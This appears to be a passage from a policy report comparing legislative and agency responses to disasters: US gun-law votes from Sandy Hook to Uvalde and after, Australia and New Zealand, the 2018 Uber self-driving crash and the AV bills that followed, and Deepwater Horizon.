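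Voters are more closely divided on ballot measures than in polls. In 2016, Nevada voters approved broader background checks by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected them. People who like the idea in a poll may dislike a particular law after hearing the campaign against it, and opponents may be more motivated to vote.

Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimated that a mass shooting reduced the Republican share of the vote by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it occurred. That could decide a close race, but most legislators hold safe seats and have more to fear from a primary challenger. Even this effect is in doubt, because a 2020 study by Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Baldwin found that school shootings had little or no effect on elections. Politicians' responses to shootings may not change public opinion much either. PsyPost describes an experiment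 in which partisan responses did not change people's views on gun reform.

### The votes of April 17, 2013

The killing of twenty young children and six staff at Sandy Hook gave supporters of gun control their best opportunity in years. President Obama had just won reelection, and Democrats controlled the Senate. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, both had good ratings from gun-rights groups. They wrote a compromise that would have required background checks for all sales at gun shows and online but exempted other private sales made in person (The Washington Times, 2013).

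The Senate voted on it and six other gun amendments four months after the shooting, under an agreement that each needed 60 votes to pass. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013) lists the results.

| Amendment | Effect on gun law | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchin–Toomey: checks at gun shows and online | Stricter | 54 | 46 |
| Grassley: better records, action on trafficking and mental illness | Mixed | 52 | 48 |
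| Leahy: penalties for gun trafficking | Stricter | 58 | 42 |
| Cornyn: carrying concealed guns across state lines | Looser | 57 | 43 |
| Feinstein: ban on assault weapons | Stricter | 40 | 60 |
| Burr: gun rights of veterans | Looser | 56 | 44 |
| Lautenberg: limits on large magazines | Stricter | 46 | 54 |

All seven amendments failed, although five had a majority. The proposal to let people carry concealed guns across state lines got three more votes than the one to expand background checks. Without the filibuster, a simple majority would have been enough, and the Senate might have expanded both background checks and concealed carry on the same afternoon, though some senators may have voted yes only because they knew an amendment would fail.

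According to ProPublica's breakdown, only four Republicans voted for Manchin–Toomey, while 41 Republicans and five Democrats voted against it. One of the five was the majority leader, Harry Reid, who supported the amendment but voted no so that he could bring it back later. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) describes the other four as senators from rural states. Even with 60 votes, the amendment would have gone to a Republican House that had shown little interest in it.

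Opponents also argued, reasonably, that a wider background check would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, because he used weapons his mother had bought legally. The assault weapons ban and the magazine limit were more relevant to the shooting, but neither won even a simple majority.

### From 2013 to Uvalde

Congress did very little about guns over the next nine years. After a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016, the Senate rejected four proposals, two from each party. In 2018, a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress attached two modest measures to a spending bill. One pushed agencies to submit records to the background check system, and the other paid for school security. The House passed universal background checks in 2019 and again in 2021, but the Senate never voted on either bill.

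In the Las Vegas shooting of 2017, the gunman fired on a concert crowd using bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Congress left the matter to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) instead of passing a law, and the ATF banned bump stocks by reinterpreting an existing law on machine guns. The Supreme Court threw out the ban in 2024, holding that the law did not cover bump stocks.

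In May 2022, a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later, an 18-year-old killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Twenty senators from both parties negotiated a compromise, and 14 Republicans joined Democrats in an early vote to advance it, as Blad (2022) reported in *The Senate Gun Bill*. The bill passed the Senate 65 to 33 and the House 234 to 193, and President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after Uvalde. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence, called it the first gun reform legislation to pass both chambers in nearly three decades.

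### Why the 2022 act passed

Seven Republican senators who had voted against Manchin–Toomey in 2013 voted for the 2022 act, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, and John Cornyn, who had negotiated it. Their positions had changed less than the bill, which left out universal background checks and bans on particular weapons. It also did not raise the minimum age for buying a rifle, a change that would have directly affected the Uvalde gunman.

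The provisions that remained were easier to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act (P.L. 117-159)* (2022) shows that much of the act concerned mental health, Medicaid and schools. Its gun provisions mostly concerned criminals, young buyers and people who sell guns for profit. States could use the act's funding for "red flag" programs, which let a court take guns from someone dangerous, but they could also spend it on mental health courts or drug courts.

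Timing also helped. Only two of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the act were up for reelection that November, and four were retiring. Democrats held the House and the presidency, so a compromise that passed the Senate would become law, which probably would not have happened in 2013. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, was weaker after years of financial scandal and lawsuits. Two massacres ten days apart no doubt added pressure, but Congress had also been under pressure in 2013.

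The statute was partial by the standard used for the other disasters. The Uvalde gunman had bought his weapons legally and had no known record that the new checks on young buyers would have found.

### What has happened to the act since 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within weeks ordered a review of federal gun policy. Congress has not repealed the act, although the Congressional Record (2025) lists a House bill to undo its support for red flag laws and some of its funding for background checks. Pressure on the act has come mainly through grants, regulations and the courts.

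| Part of the 2022 act | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers under 21 | Added a search of juvenile records, taking up to 10 business days | Still law |
| Straw purchases and trafficking | Made buying a gun for someone else, and trafficking, clearer federal crimes | Still law |
| Dating partners | Extended the gun ban for domestic violence convictions to them | Still law |
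| Dealer licensing | Required a license for more people who sell guns for profit | Still law, but a court struck down the main rule carrying it out |
| School mental health | Paid for counselors and their training | Education Department moved to end about $1 billion in grants |
| State crisis programs | Offered $750 million for red flag programs and special courts | House bill would repeal support for red flag laws |
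| Gun shop employees | Let dealers run background checks on staff | Final rule issued in October 2026 |

The dealer licensing provision had the most potential, because licensed dealers have to run background checks. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule specifying who needed a license. Fortune (2024) reported that Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, blocked it soon afterwards. His court vacated the rule on June 12, 2026, according to News2A's *District Court Permanently Vacates ATF's Biden-Era 'Engaged in the Business' Rule*.

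ATF has appealed, but it is not trying to save most of the rule. In *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026), the agency's director, Robert Cekada, says he wants to keep a few practical definitions and remove the presumptions about who counts as a dealer. He argues that the government should have to prove that someone is selling illegally under the definition Congress enacted. This is a fair reading of an executive's duty, but the definition is vague, and without a rule few private sellers will know that the act changed anything for them.

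The school mental health grants were even easier to attack. In April 2025, the Education Department announced that they conflicted with the new administration's priorities (Schultz, 2025, *Trump Ends $1 Billion in Mental Health Grants for Schools*). The money had helped win Republican votes for the act in 2022.

One small provision has moved forward. A rule the FBI completed in October 2026 lets dealers run background checks on employees who handle guns (Parsons, 2026, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*). The checks are voluntary, so the industry had little reason to oppose them.

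The parts that remain law depend on enforcement. Everytown's *Trump Administration Actions on Gun Violence So Far*, a timeline by the country's best-funded gun-control group, cites reports that 80 percent of ATF's special agents were moved to immigration work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration rolls back dozens of gun regulations* (2026) says only that hundreds of officials were. It also describes more than three dozen rules that the administration wants to scrap or loosen. ATF's own analysis of one of these changes, which would let more people with a history of mental illness own guns, listed risks as serious as "potential mass casualty events." Cekada said the agency had tried to list even remote possibilities. The White House argues that Biden had used regulations to bypass Congress, and supporters point out that many of the changes only restore the rules of a few years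 ago.

### Australia and New Zealand

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semiautomatic rifles and shotguns, register all guns and require owners to give a genuine reason for having one. The government bought back about 650,000 guns. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. On April 10, the country's parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semiautomatic weapons.

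Both publics were horrified, as Americans were after Sandy Hook, but the two countries' institutions made it much easier to act. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister normally leads a majority in the lower house and can usually deliver the votes for a promised reform. Neither country has a filibuster or a constitutional right to bear arms. New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, and its courts cannot strike down a statute.

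Australia did have one serious veto point, because its constitution gives the national parliament no general power over guns and every state had to change its own law. John Howard, the conservative prime minister, threatened a referendum to take that power from the states if they refused. They all did so, though a 2017 review by Philip Alpers and Amélie Rossetti found that none had fully complied with the National Firearms Agreement.

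The response to the Bondi Beach attack makes it easier to distinguish the effect of institutions from that of public mood, because this time the Australian parties disagreed. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration in Sydney. One of them held a gun license and legally owned six guns. New South Wales limited most owners to four guns on December 24, and the federal parliament passed a new national buyback and tighter import rules on January 20. The conservative opposition voted against the federal law. The governing Labor Party lacked a Senate majority, but it needed only a simple majority to pass the law and reached one with votes from the Greens. A similar margin would have fallen short in the US Senate. Queensland and other states resisted the buyback, so a federal system could still slow the reform after it passed.

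A political system that makes laws easier to pass does not guarantee reform. After a gunman killed 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, New Zealand tightened its gun law only modestly. In 1997 a judge's official review recommended registering all guns and banning military-style semiautomatics, but governments adopted neither recommendation for more than twenty years. Parliament could have passed both at any time, and in 2019 it voted 119 to 1 for tighter gun law.

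### Other explanations for the deadlock

The usual explanation is the influence of organized gun owners, which is real. Laurent Bouton and colleagues found in *Guns and Votes* (2014) that Democratic senators were more likely to vote for gun rights as their elections approached. Their explanation is that a minority of voters will choose a candidate on this issue alone, while the larger group that favors gun control cares more about other issues. In 2013, Colorado voters recalled two Democratic state senators who had supported new gun laws. But by 2022 the NRA's troubles had weakened it, and most Republicans in both chambers of Congress still voted against a mild gun control bill. Gun rights had by then become part of what it meant to be a Republican, and legislators probably needed little lobbying.

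The Constitution is a weaker explanation for the defeat of Manchin–Toomey in 2013. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi said in a press release, *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), that he would not support any attempt to infringe the Second Amendment. He may well have believed that Manchin–Toomey did so, but the Supreme Court had described conditions on the commercial sale of guns as presumptively lawful in 2008. Courts have become a much bigger obstacle since then. On June 23, 2022, the day the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the Supreme Court ruled that gun laws must be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulation. According to Everytown's timeline, the Justice Department urged the court in September 2026 to find assault weapons bans unconstitutional. One of the two cases concerns Connecticut, which expanded its ban after Sandy Hook.

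Some of the disagreement reflects real doubt about which laws work. RAND's long-running review of gun research has found little conclusive evidence on how most laws affect mass shootings, which are so rare that a real effect is hard to detect. Congress added to the uncertainty by discouraging federal research on gun violence from 1996 until it resumed funding in 2019. Researchers still argue about how many lives Australia's 1996 reforms saved, since gun deaths were already falling. But uncertainty alone would split both parties, so it can't explain why 41 of 45 Republican senators took one side in 2013 and nearly all Democrats took the other.

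Party division therefore explains the most about how Congress responds to mass shootings, especially together with the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The other explanations help show how the parties grew so far apart, and the courts increasingly decide how much of either side's gains will last.

### Whether repetition helps

Repeated shootings could make people more willing to act or more used to inaction. Gallup found that the share of Americans dissatisfied with the country's gun laws rose from 42 percent in 2012 to 56 percent in 2022, but Chen and Kappelman suspect that one more shooting seldom influences legislators because there have been so many already.

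Advocacy groups last longer than public attention to a shooting. Shannon Watts started the group that became Moms Demand Action the day after Sandy Hook, and former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, whom a gunman had shot in 2011, founded another a few weeks later. Students from Parkland started a third in 2018. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected each new shooting to bring out better-informed campaigners with specific policies ready. Some of the 2022 act's provisions, including the one on dating partners, had been proposed years before Uvalde.

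Gun-rights groups have also built on their victories. The number of states that let adults carry concealed handguns without a permit rose from four in 2012 to 29 by 2024. Most of those laws probably had little to do with any particular shooting. Still, after the same ten years of massacres, gun law was stricter in Democratic states and looser in Republican ones, and Congress had passed one narrow statute.

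## A death while a bill was pending: the 2018 Uber self-driving crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A bill on self-driving cars was already before the Senate, but its main purpose was to put more of them on the road and stop states from regulating their design. People who thought the crash showed a need for stricter rules had no bill of their own near a vote, though they now had another reason to block this one. The bill died that December, and Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of self-driving cars.

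An accident helps whichever proposal is ready, and sometimes the only ready proposal would loosen the rules. Opponents can then use the accident to defeat it, but the old law stays in place. In 2018 that law was permissive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had none for how well software must drive. A company could test its software on public roads without federal approval if the state allowed it. An AI accident could have the same result if the main bill before Congress at the time would override state AI laws.

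### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't issue rules.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. It was dark, but the street was lit. Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

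| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
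| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, for more than four seconds it failed to recognize that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane.

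### Why the car did not brake

The software didn't recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software was programmed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

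The delay probably mattered less than the earlier errors. Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build, and a rough calculation from that limit suggests the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking at once.

Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. It could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving software was running, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research group got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash,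 Uber and Volvo engineers found a way to run both systems together.

### The operator and her employer

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down toward the center console, where the phone was. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react.

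Inattention was also a predictable result of the job. Research on people who supervise machines shows that they pay less attention as the machine gets more reliable, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Managers should have realized then that the problem went beyond one employee. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan.

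The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Arizona had attracted the tests partly because it required so little of companies. California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016, after the company refused to apply for a permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where it needed neither a permit nor an approved safety plan. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but it had still not set up an approval process for testing when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

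The NTSB made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety report, and should evaluate those reports. Companies could already submit them voluntarily.
- Arizona should require companies to apply for permission, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and should have experts review each application.
- The association of state motor vehicle agencies should encourage other states to do the same.
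- Uber should finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

NHTSA (2020) replied in March of that year, but kept the reports voluntary.

### The two bills

The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. In October the Senate commerce committee unanimously approved the AV START Act, a similar bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat.

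Carmakers mainly wanted two things from the bills. The first was permission to sell more cars without a steering wheel, pedals or other equipment that federal standards required. NHTSA could exempt up to 2,500 cars a year per manufacturer. The House bill would have raised that limit to 100,000 in stages, and the Senate bill to 80,000. The second was preemption of state rules on how self-driving systems were designed and how well they performed. States would still have licensed drivers, registered cars and set traffic rules. But the law firm Steptoe pointed out that rules for vehicles are hard to separate from rules for drivers when the vehicle drives itself. California's permit system could therefore easily have ended up in court.

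In return, companies would have had to send NHTSA a safety report on their vehicles. This was close to what the NTSB later recommended, except that NHTSA could not have used the report as grounds to keep a vehicle off the road. The bill's defeat ended a threat to state regulation, but it also prevented a modest federal safety requirement.

Supporters also argued that delay would cost lives. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB put highway deaths in 2018 at 36,560 and linked most of them to human error. These deaths are a good reason to want safe self-driving cars soon, but they don't show that the cars of 2018 were safer than human drivers.

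### How much the crash mattered

The AV START Act faced opposition in the Senate before Herzberg died. Its supporters hoped to pass it without a long debate, which requires every senator's consent. Senators can signal an objection by placing a "hold" on a bill, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* reported holds by one Republican and several Democrats. The Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, was worried about state laws protecting car dealers. Edward Markey of Massachusetts wanted stronger rules on defects, hacking and privacy. Dianne Feinstein of California said in December 2017 that she did not want untested cars on freeways. The Verge reported on March 16, 2018, two days before the crash, that five Democrats were holding up the bill.

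The same five senators were still blocking the bill months later. The crash had given them a vivid example of the risks, and the libertarian magazine Reason wrote that it made cautious senators more reluctant to go ahead. In surveys by AAA, the motorists' association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car also rose, from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent the next spring, although a fatal Tesla crash five days after Herzberg's death may have contributed. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Thune argued instead that the Tempe crash showed why Congress needed to update the rules and give regulators more expertise.

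By the end of the year, negotiators had turned to the rules for lawsuits. Robotaxi passengers may agree in the app's terms to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court, and trial lawyers wanted the bill to protect passengers' right to sue and preserve claims under state law. In December their association endorsed new language on both points, then turned against the bill within days because of changes elsewhere in the draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Democrats had been expected to follow the association's lead. Consumer groups separately warned that the bill would override state privacy laws (Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Privacy Organizations Call on Senate to Block AV START Act* (2018)).

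Thune gave up on the bill on December 19. "You can put a nail in that coffin," he said, as Dodge (2018) reported in *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*. Supporters had tried to add the bill to year-end spending legislation, but talks on that legislation were collapsing over President Trump's border wall.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) attributed the bill's failure mostly to trial lawyers and other groups that objected late, and did not list the crash as a cause. Later events support this. Thune tried to revive the legislation in 2021, when Tempe was no longer in the news, and trial lawyers and unions stopped him again. The crash probably hurt the bill most by delaying it. It made a quick vote in spring 2018 very unlikely, and after Democrats won the House that November, opponents could expect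 better terms if they waited.

Safety groups welcomed the bill's defeat and, in Consumer Reports' *Joint statement on failure of controversial driverless car bill* (2018), looked forward to "a Better and Safer Bill in 2019". They may have been right about the bill, but no better one became law in 2019 or the seven years that followed.

### Who was held responsible

Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the decision on criminal charges to a neighboring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

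Vasquez's case went back to the local prosecutors, and a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was the most junior person involved and the only one charged, and her conviction did not address the software or the staffing decisions.

Uber did suffer commercially. It stopped testing for nine months, and in December 2020 it agreed to transfer the whole division to a competitor, Aurora. When it resumed testing, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph. It put two people in each car, with a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It also ended the one-second delay and programmed the software to remember where an object had been after reclassifying it. These safety changes were voluntary, and other companies did not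 have to copy them.

### State permits and federal crash reports

California filled part of the gap. Companies need one permit from its motor vehicle department to test with a driver, another to test without one and a third to operate commercially, and the department can suspend any of them. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The existing permit system allowed the department to act quickly. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

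Other states have been slower. Arizona wrote much of its light regulation into statute in 2021. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars, but the state now requires companies to get its authorization before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The legislature passed that requirement in 2025, before a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. It took effect after those incidents, in the spring of 2026 (ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

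NHTSA's main step was a June 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving fully self-driving systems or driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. The agency issued the order under its power to investigate defects, which was much faster than writing a rule. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

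The Trump administration relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and no longer have to report some less serious ones. The order is binding, but it is a substitute for legislation, and NHTSA can weaken or withdraw it without Congress. It also applies only after something has gone wrong, so in 2018 it would have required Uber to report Herzberg's death but not to put a second person in the car.

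Investigations and recalls are the other federal tools. Recalling a self-driving car often just means updating the whole fleet's software, so a recall can fix a fault quickly once someone has found it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

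NHTSA now plans to write standards for how self-driving cars behave, with tests to measure that behavior, and hopes to finish before Trump's term ends. But so far it has planned only to ask for comments. Its work on removing old requirements is further along, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the rule that driverless cars must have a brake pedal.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress introduced several narrower bills in 2025. Markey's bill to limit self-driving cars to the conditions their makers had designed them for did not become law, nor did a House Republican's bill to set national rules for driverless trucks.

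The main bill on self-driving cars is again called the SELF DRIVE Act. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft for a House hearing in January 2026. The law firm Sidley noted it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of self-driving vehicles. It would set safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026) told the hearing that the draft would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already required.

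A subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10 (The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026)). Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship, voted no but still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). Preemption was one of the main disputes, as it had been eight years earlier.

Legislation on self-driving trucks has made more progress. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with a section on self-driving trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarizes its contents. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, with documented evidence, that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials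 or mainly children would need a human operator on board. The bill would also turn NHTSA's crash-reporting order into a formal requirement. It keeps the existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws, which avoids the fight over taking new powers from the states.

Some safety advocates still want Democrats to drop the bill, which they say would weaken truck safety standards and put untested vehicles on the road. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee from January, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). If the bill is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

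## Agency changes in place of a statute: Deepwater Horizon

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department used powers it already had, as NHTSA did on a much smaller scale when it ordered companies to report self-driving crashes in 2021. Within eighteen months, the department had broken up the offshore drilling regulator and issued new safety rules. Congress passed no law on drilling safety, then or later.

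An agency can move quickly because it avoids most of the veto points that stop bills. The federal government controls the seabed beyond state waters. Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, the Interior Department leases it to oil companies and decides whether each well may go ahead. The department could therefore halt drilling almost at once and set conditions for restarting it. After an AI accident, an agency could do the same only if it already had such power over the product or the company.

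Agency action is fast, but it lets legislators say the problem is being handled, and a later administration can undo an agency's rules and orders with new ones. For offshore drilling, there is plenty of evidence of such reversals, but much less evidence that agency action reduced the pressure on Congress.

### The blowout

BP was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo under about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. The cement meant to keep oil and gas out at the bottom of the well failed, and rig staff misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure. The crew then began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud that had been holding the gas down. Gas shot up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers.

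The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a 450-ton stack of valves and rams on the seabed. Some of its rams had blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. A forensic review described in Inside Climate News' *A Year After BP Spill, Drilling Risks Linger* (2011) found that the preventer could not seal the well because the pipe was off center. The industry had no equipment ready to cap a well at that depth, and oil flowed for 87 days.

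Government scientists estimated that nearly five million barrels escaped. A federal judge later put the figure at 4 million. About 3.2 million of those reached the Gulf, and BP's ships collected the rest. By either estimate, this was the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

The Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge of offshore drilling, had a conflict of interest from the start. The Reagan administration created it in 1982 to lease the seabed, collect the royalties and regulate safety. *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020), a history by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites the presidential commission's finding that raising revenue became the agency's dominant objective. Its inspectors also lacked the technical knowledge to keep up with deepwater drilling.

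### The bills of 2010

In the year after the explosion, members of Congress introduced more than 150 bills on offshore drilling and held more than 60 hearings, according to HuffPost. At one of the hearings, BP's rivals distanced themselves from the way it had drilled the well.

The House passed the main bill, the CLEAR Act, by 209 votes to 193 on July 30. It would have required blowout preventers to have two sets of blind shear rams, the blades that cut and seal the pipe. BP's had one. According to Hughes in *US House Passes Offshore Drilling Bill 209-193; Senate Fate Uncertain*, companies would also have had to run a cement test that BP had skipped. The bill would have raised the maximum fine for willful violations from $100,000 to $10 million and removed the $75 million cap on a company's liability for economic damage from a spill.

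Other provisions had little to do with well control. The Los Angeles Times' *House approves oil spill legislation* (2010) lists a new tax of $2 a barrel to buy land for parks and wildlife refuges, and a requirement that companies renegotiate royalty-free leases from the 1990s. Another clause, apparently aimed at BP, would have denied leases to any company with more than ten deaths from safety violations over seven years. Eleven people had just died on the Deepwater Horizon.

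Only two Republicans voted for the CLEAR Act, according to Rep. John Garamendi's office. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat who voted no, had estimated that about 30 members of his party opposed it. A separate bill to protect offshore workers who report hazards had much more support and passed the House 315 to 93. Democrats held about 255 seats, so at least 60 Republicans must have voted for it. The Senate didn't pass either bill.

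In late June, the Senate energy committee unanimously approved a bill to reform offshore regulation. In *The Demise of the Spill Bill* (2010), Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the committee's senior Republican, gives her party's account of what followed. She complains that the bill waited five weeks while Democratic leaders counted votes for measures unrelated to the spill. Those leaders wanted a broad energy bill that limited carbon emissions, but gave up on the limit in late July for lack of support. They then produced a new bill of more than 400 pages, which added incentives for electric and natural gas vehicles and for home energy improvements.

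Harry Reid, the majority leader, shelved that bill on August 3. He said several Republicans wanted more time to consider it, according to Roll Call's *Reid Punting on Oil Spill Bill* (2010). But he had also lost two Democrats from oil states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, who opposed removing the liability cap, according to EESI (2010), an environmental policy institute. Democrats and their allies had 59 seats, so without those two Reid needed three Republicans, and he had none.

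Republicans had their own bill, which would have set new safety standards, reorganized the regulator and let the president set each project's liability limit according to its risk. Murkowski thought it would have attracted votes from both parties, but the Senate never voted on it, so her view was never tested. But the committee's unanimous vote is good evidence that senators could have agreed on rules for wells if those rules had come to the floor alone. The fight was mostly about who should pay for spills, whether coastal states should get a share of drilling revenue, and how soon drilling could restart.

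Reid hoped to return to the bill in September but never brought it to a vote. Even a small measure for the victims' families failed. The House had voted to change the Death on the High Seas Act, an old law that limited what the families could recover. After cruise and shipping lines lobbied against the change, senators narrowed that measure to cover only the Deepwater Horizon deaths. Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, then blocked a vote just before the session ended in December.

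Republicans took over the House in January 2011, the same month the presidential commission published its recommendations. Doc Hastings, the new chairman of the natural resources committee, said he would wait for the remaining investigations before writing his own response to the spill. Meanwhile, he sponsored bills that opened more areas to drilling and set a deadline for permit decisions, and the House passed them that spring.

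### Report cards and the RESTORE Act

The commission's seven members later formed Oil Spill Commission Action to press for their recommendations. The group's *Assessing Progress* (2012) gave the administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D, because Congress had not yet passed any law in response to the spill. *Assessing Progress* (2013) raised Congress's grade to a D+.

The grades warrant some caution, since the commissioners were judging others by how far they had adopted the commissioners' own proposals. They also raised the industry's grade in 2013 partly because there had been no major spill in the previous twelve months, which could have been luck. Their criticism of Congress is easier to check. Congress had acted on one major recommendation, which did nothing to prevent blowouts.

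Congress passed the RESTORE Act in June 2012 as part of a highway bill. Under the Clean Water Act, companies pay penalties for each barrel they spill, and that money would normally have gone to a federal fund for cleaning up oil. The RESTORE Act sent 80 percent of the Deepwater Horizon penalties to the five Gulf states and to a council for restoring the coast. BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion in these penalties, of which about $4.4 billion went to the Gulf.

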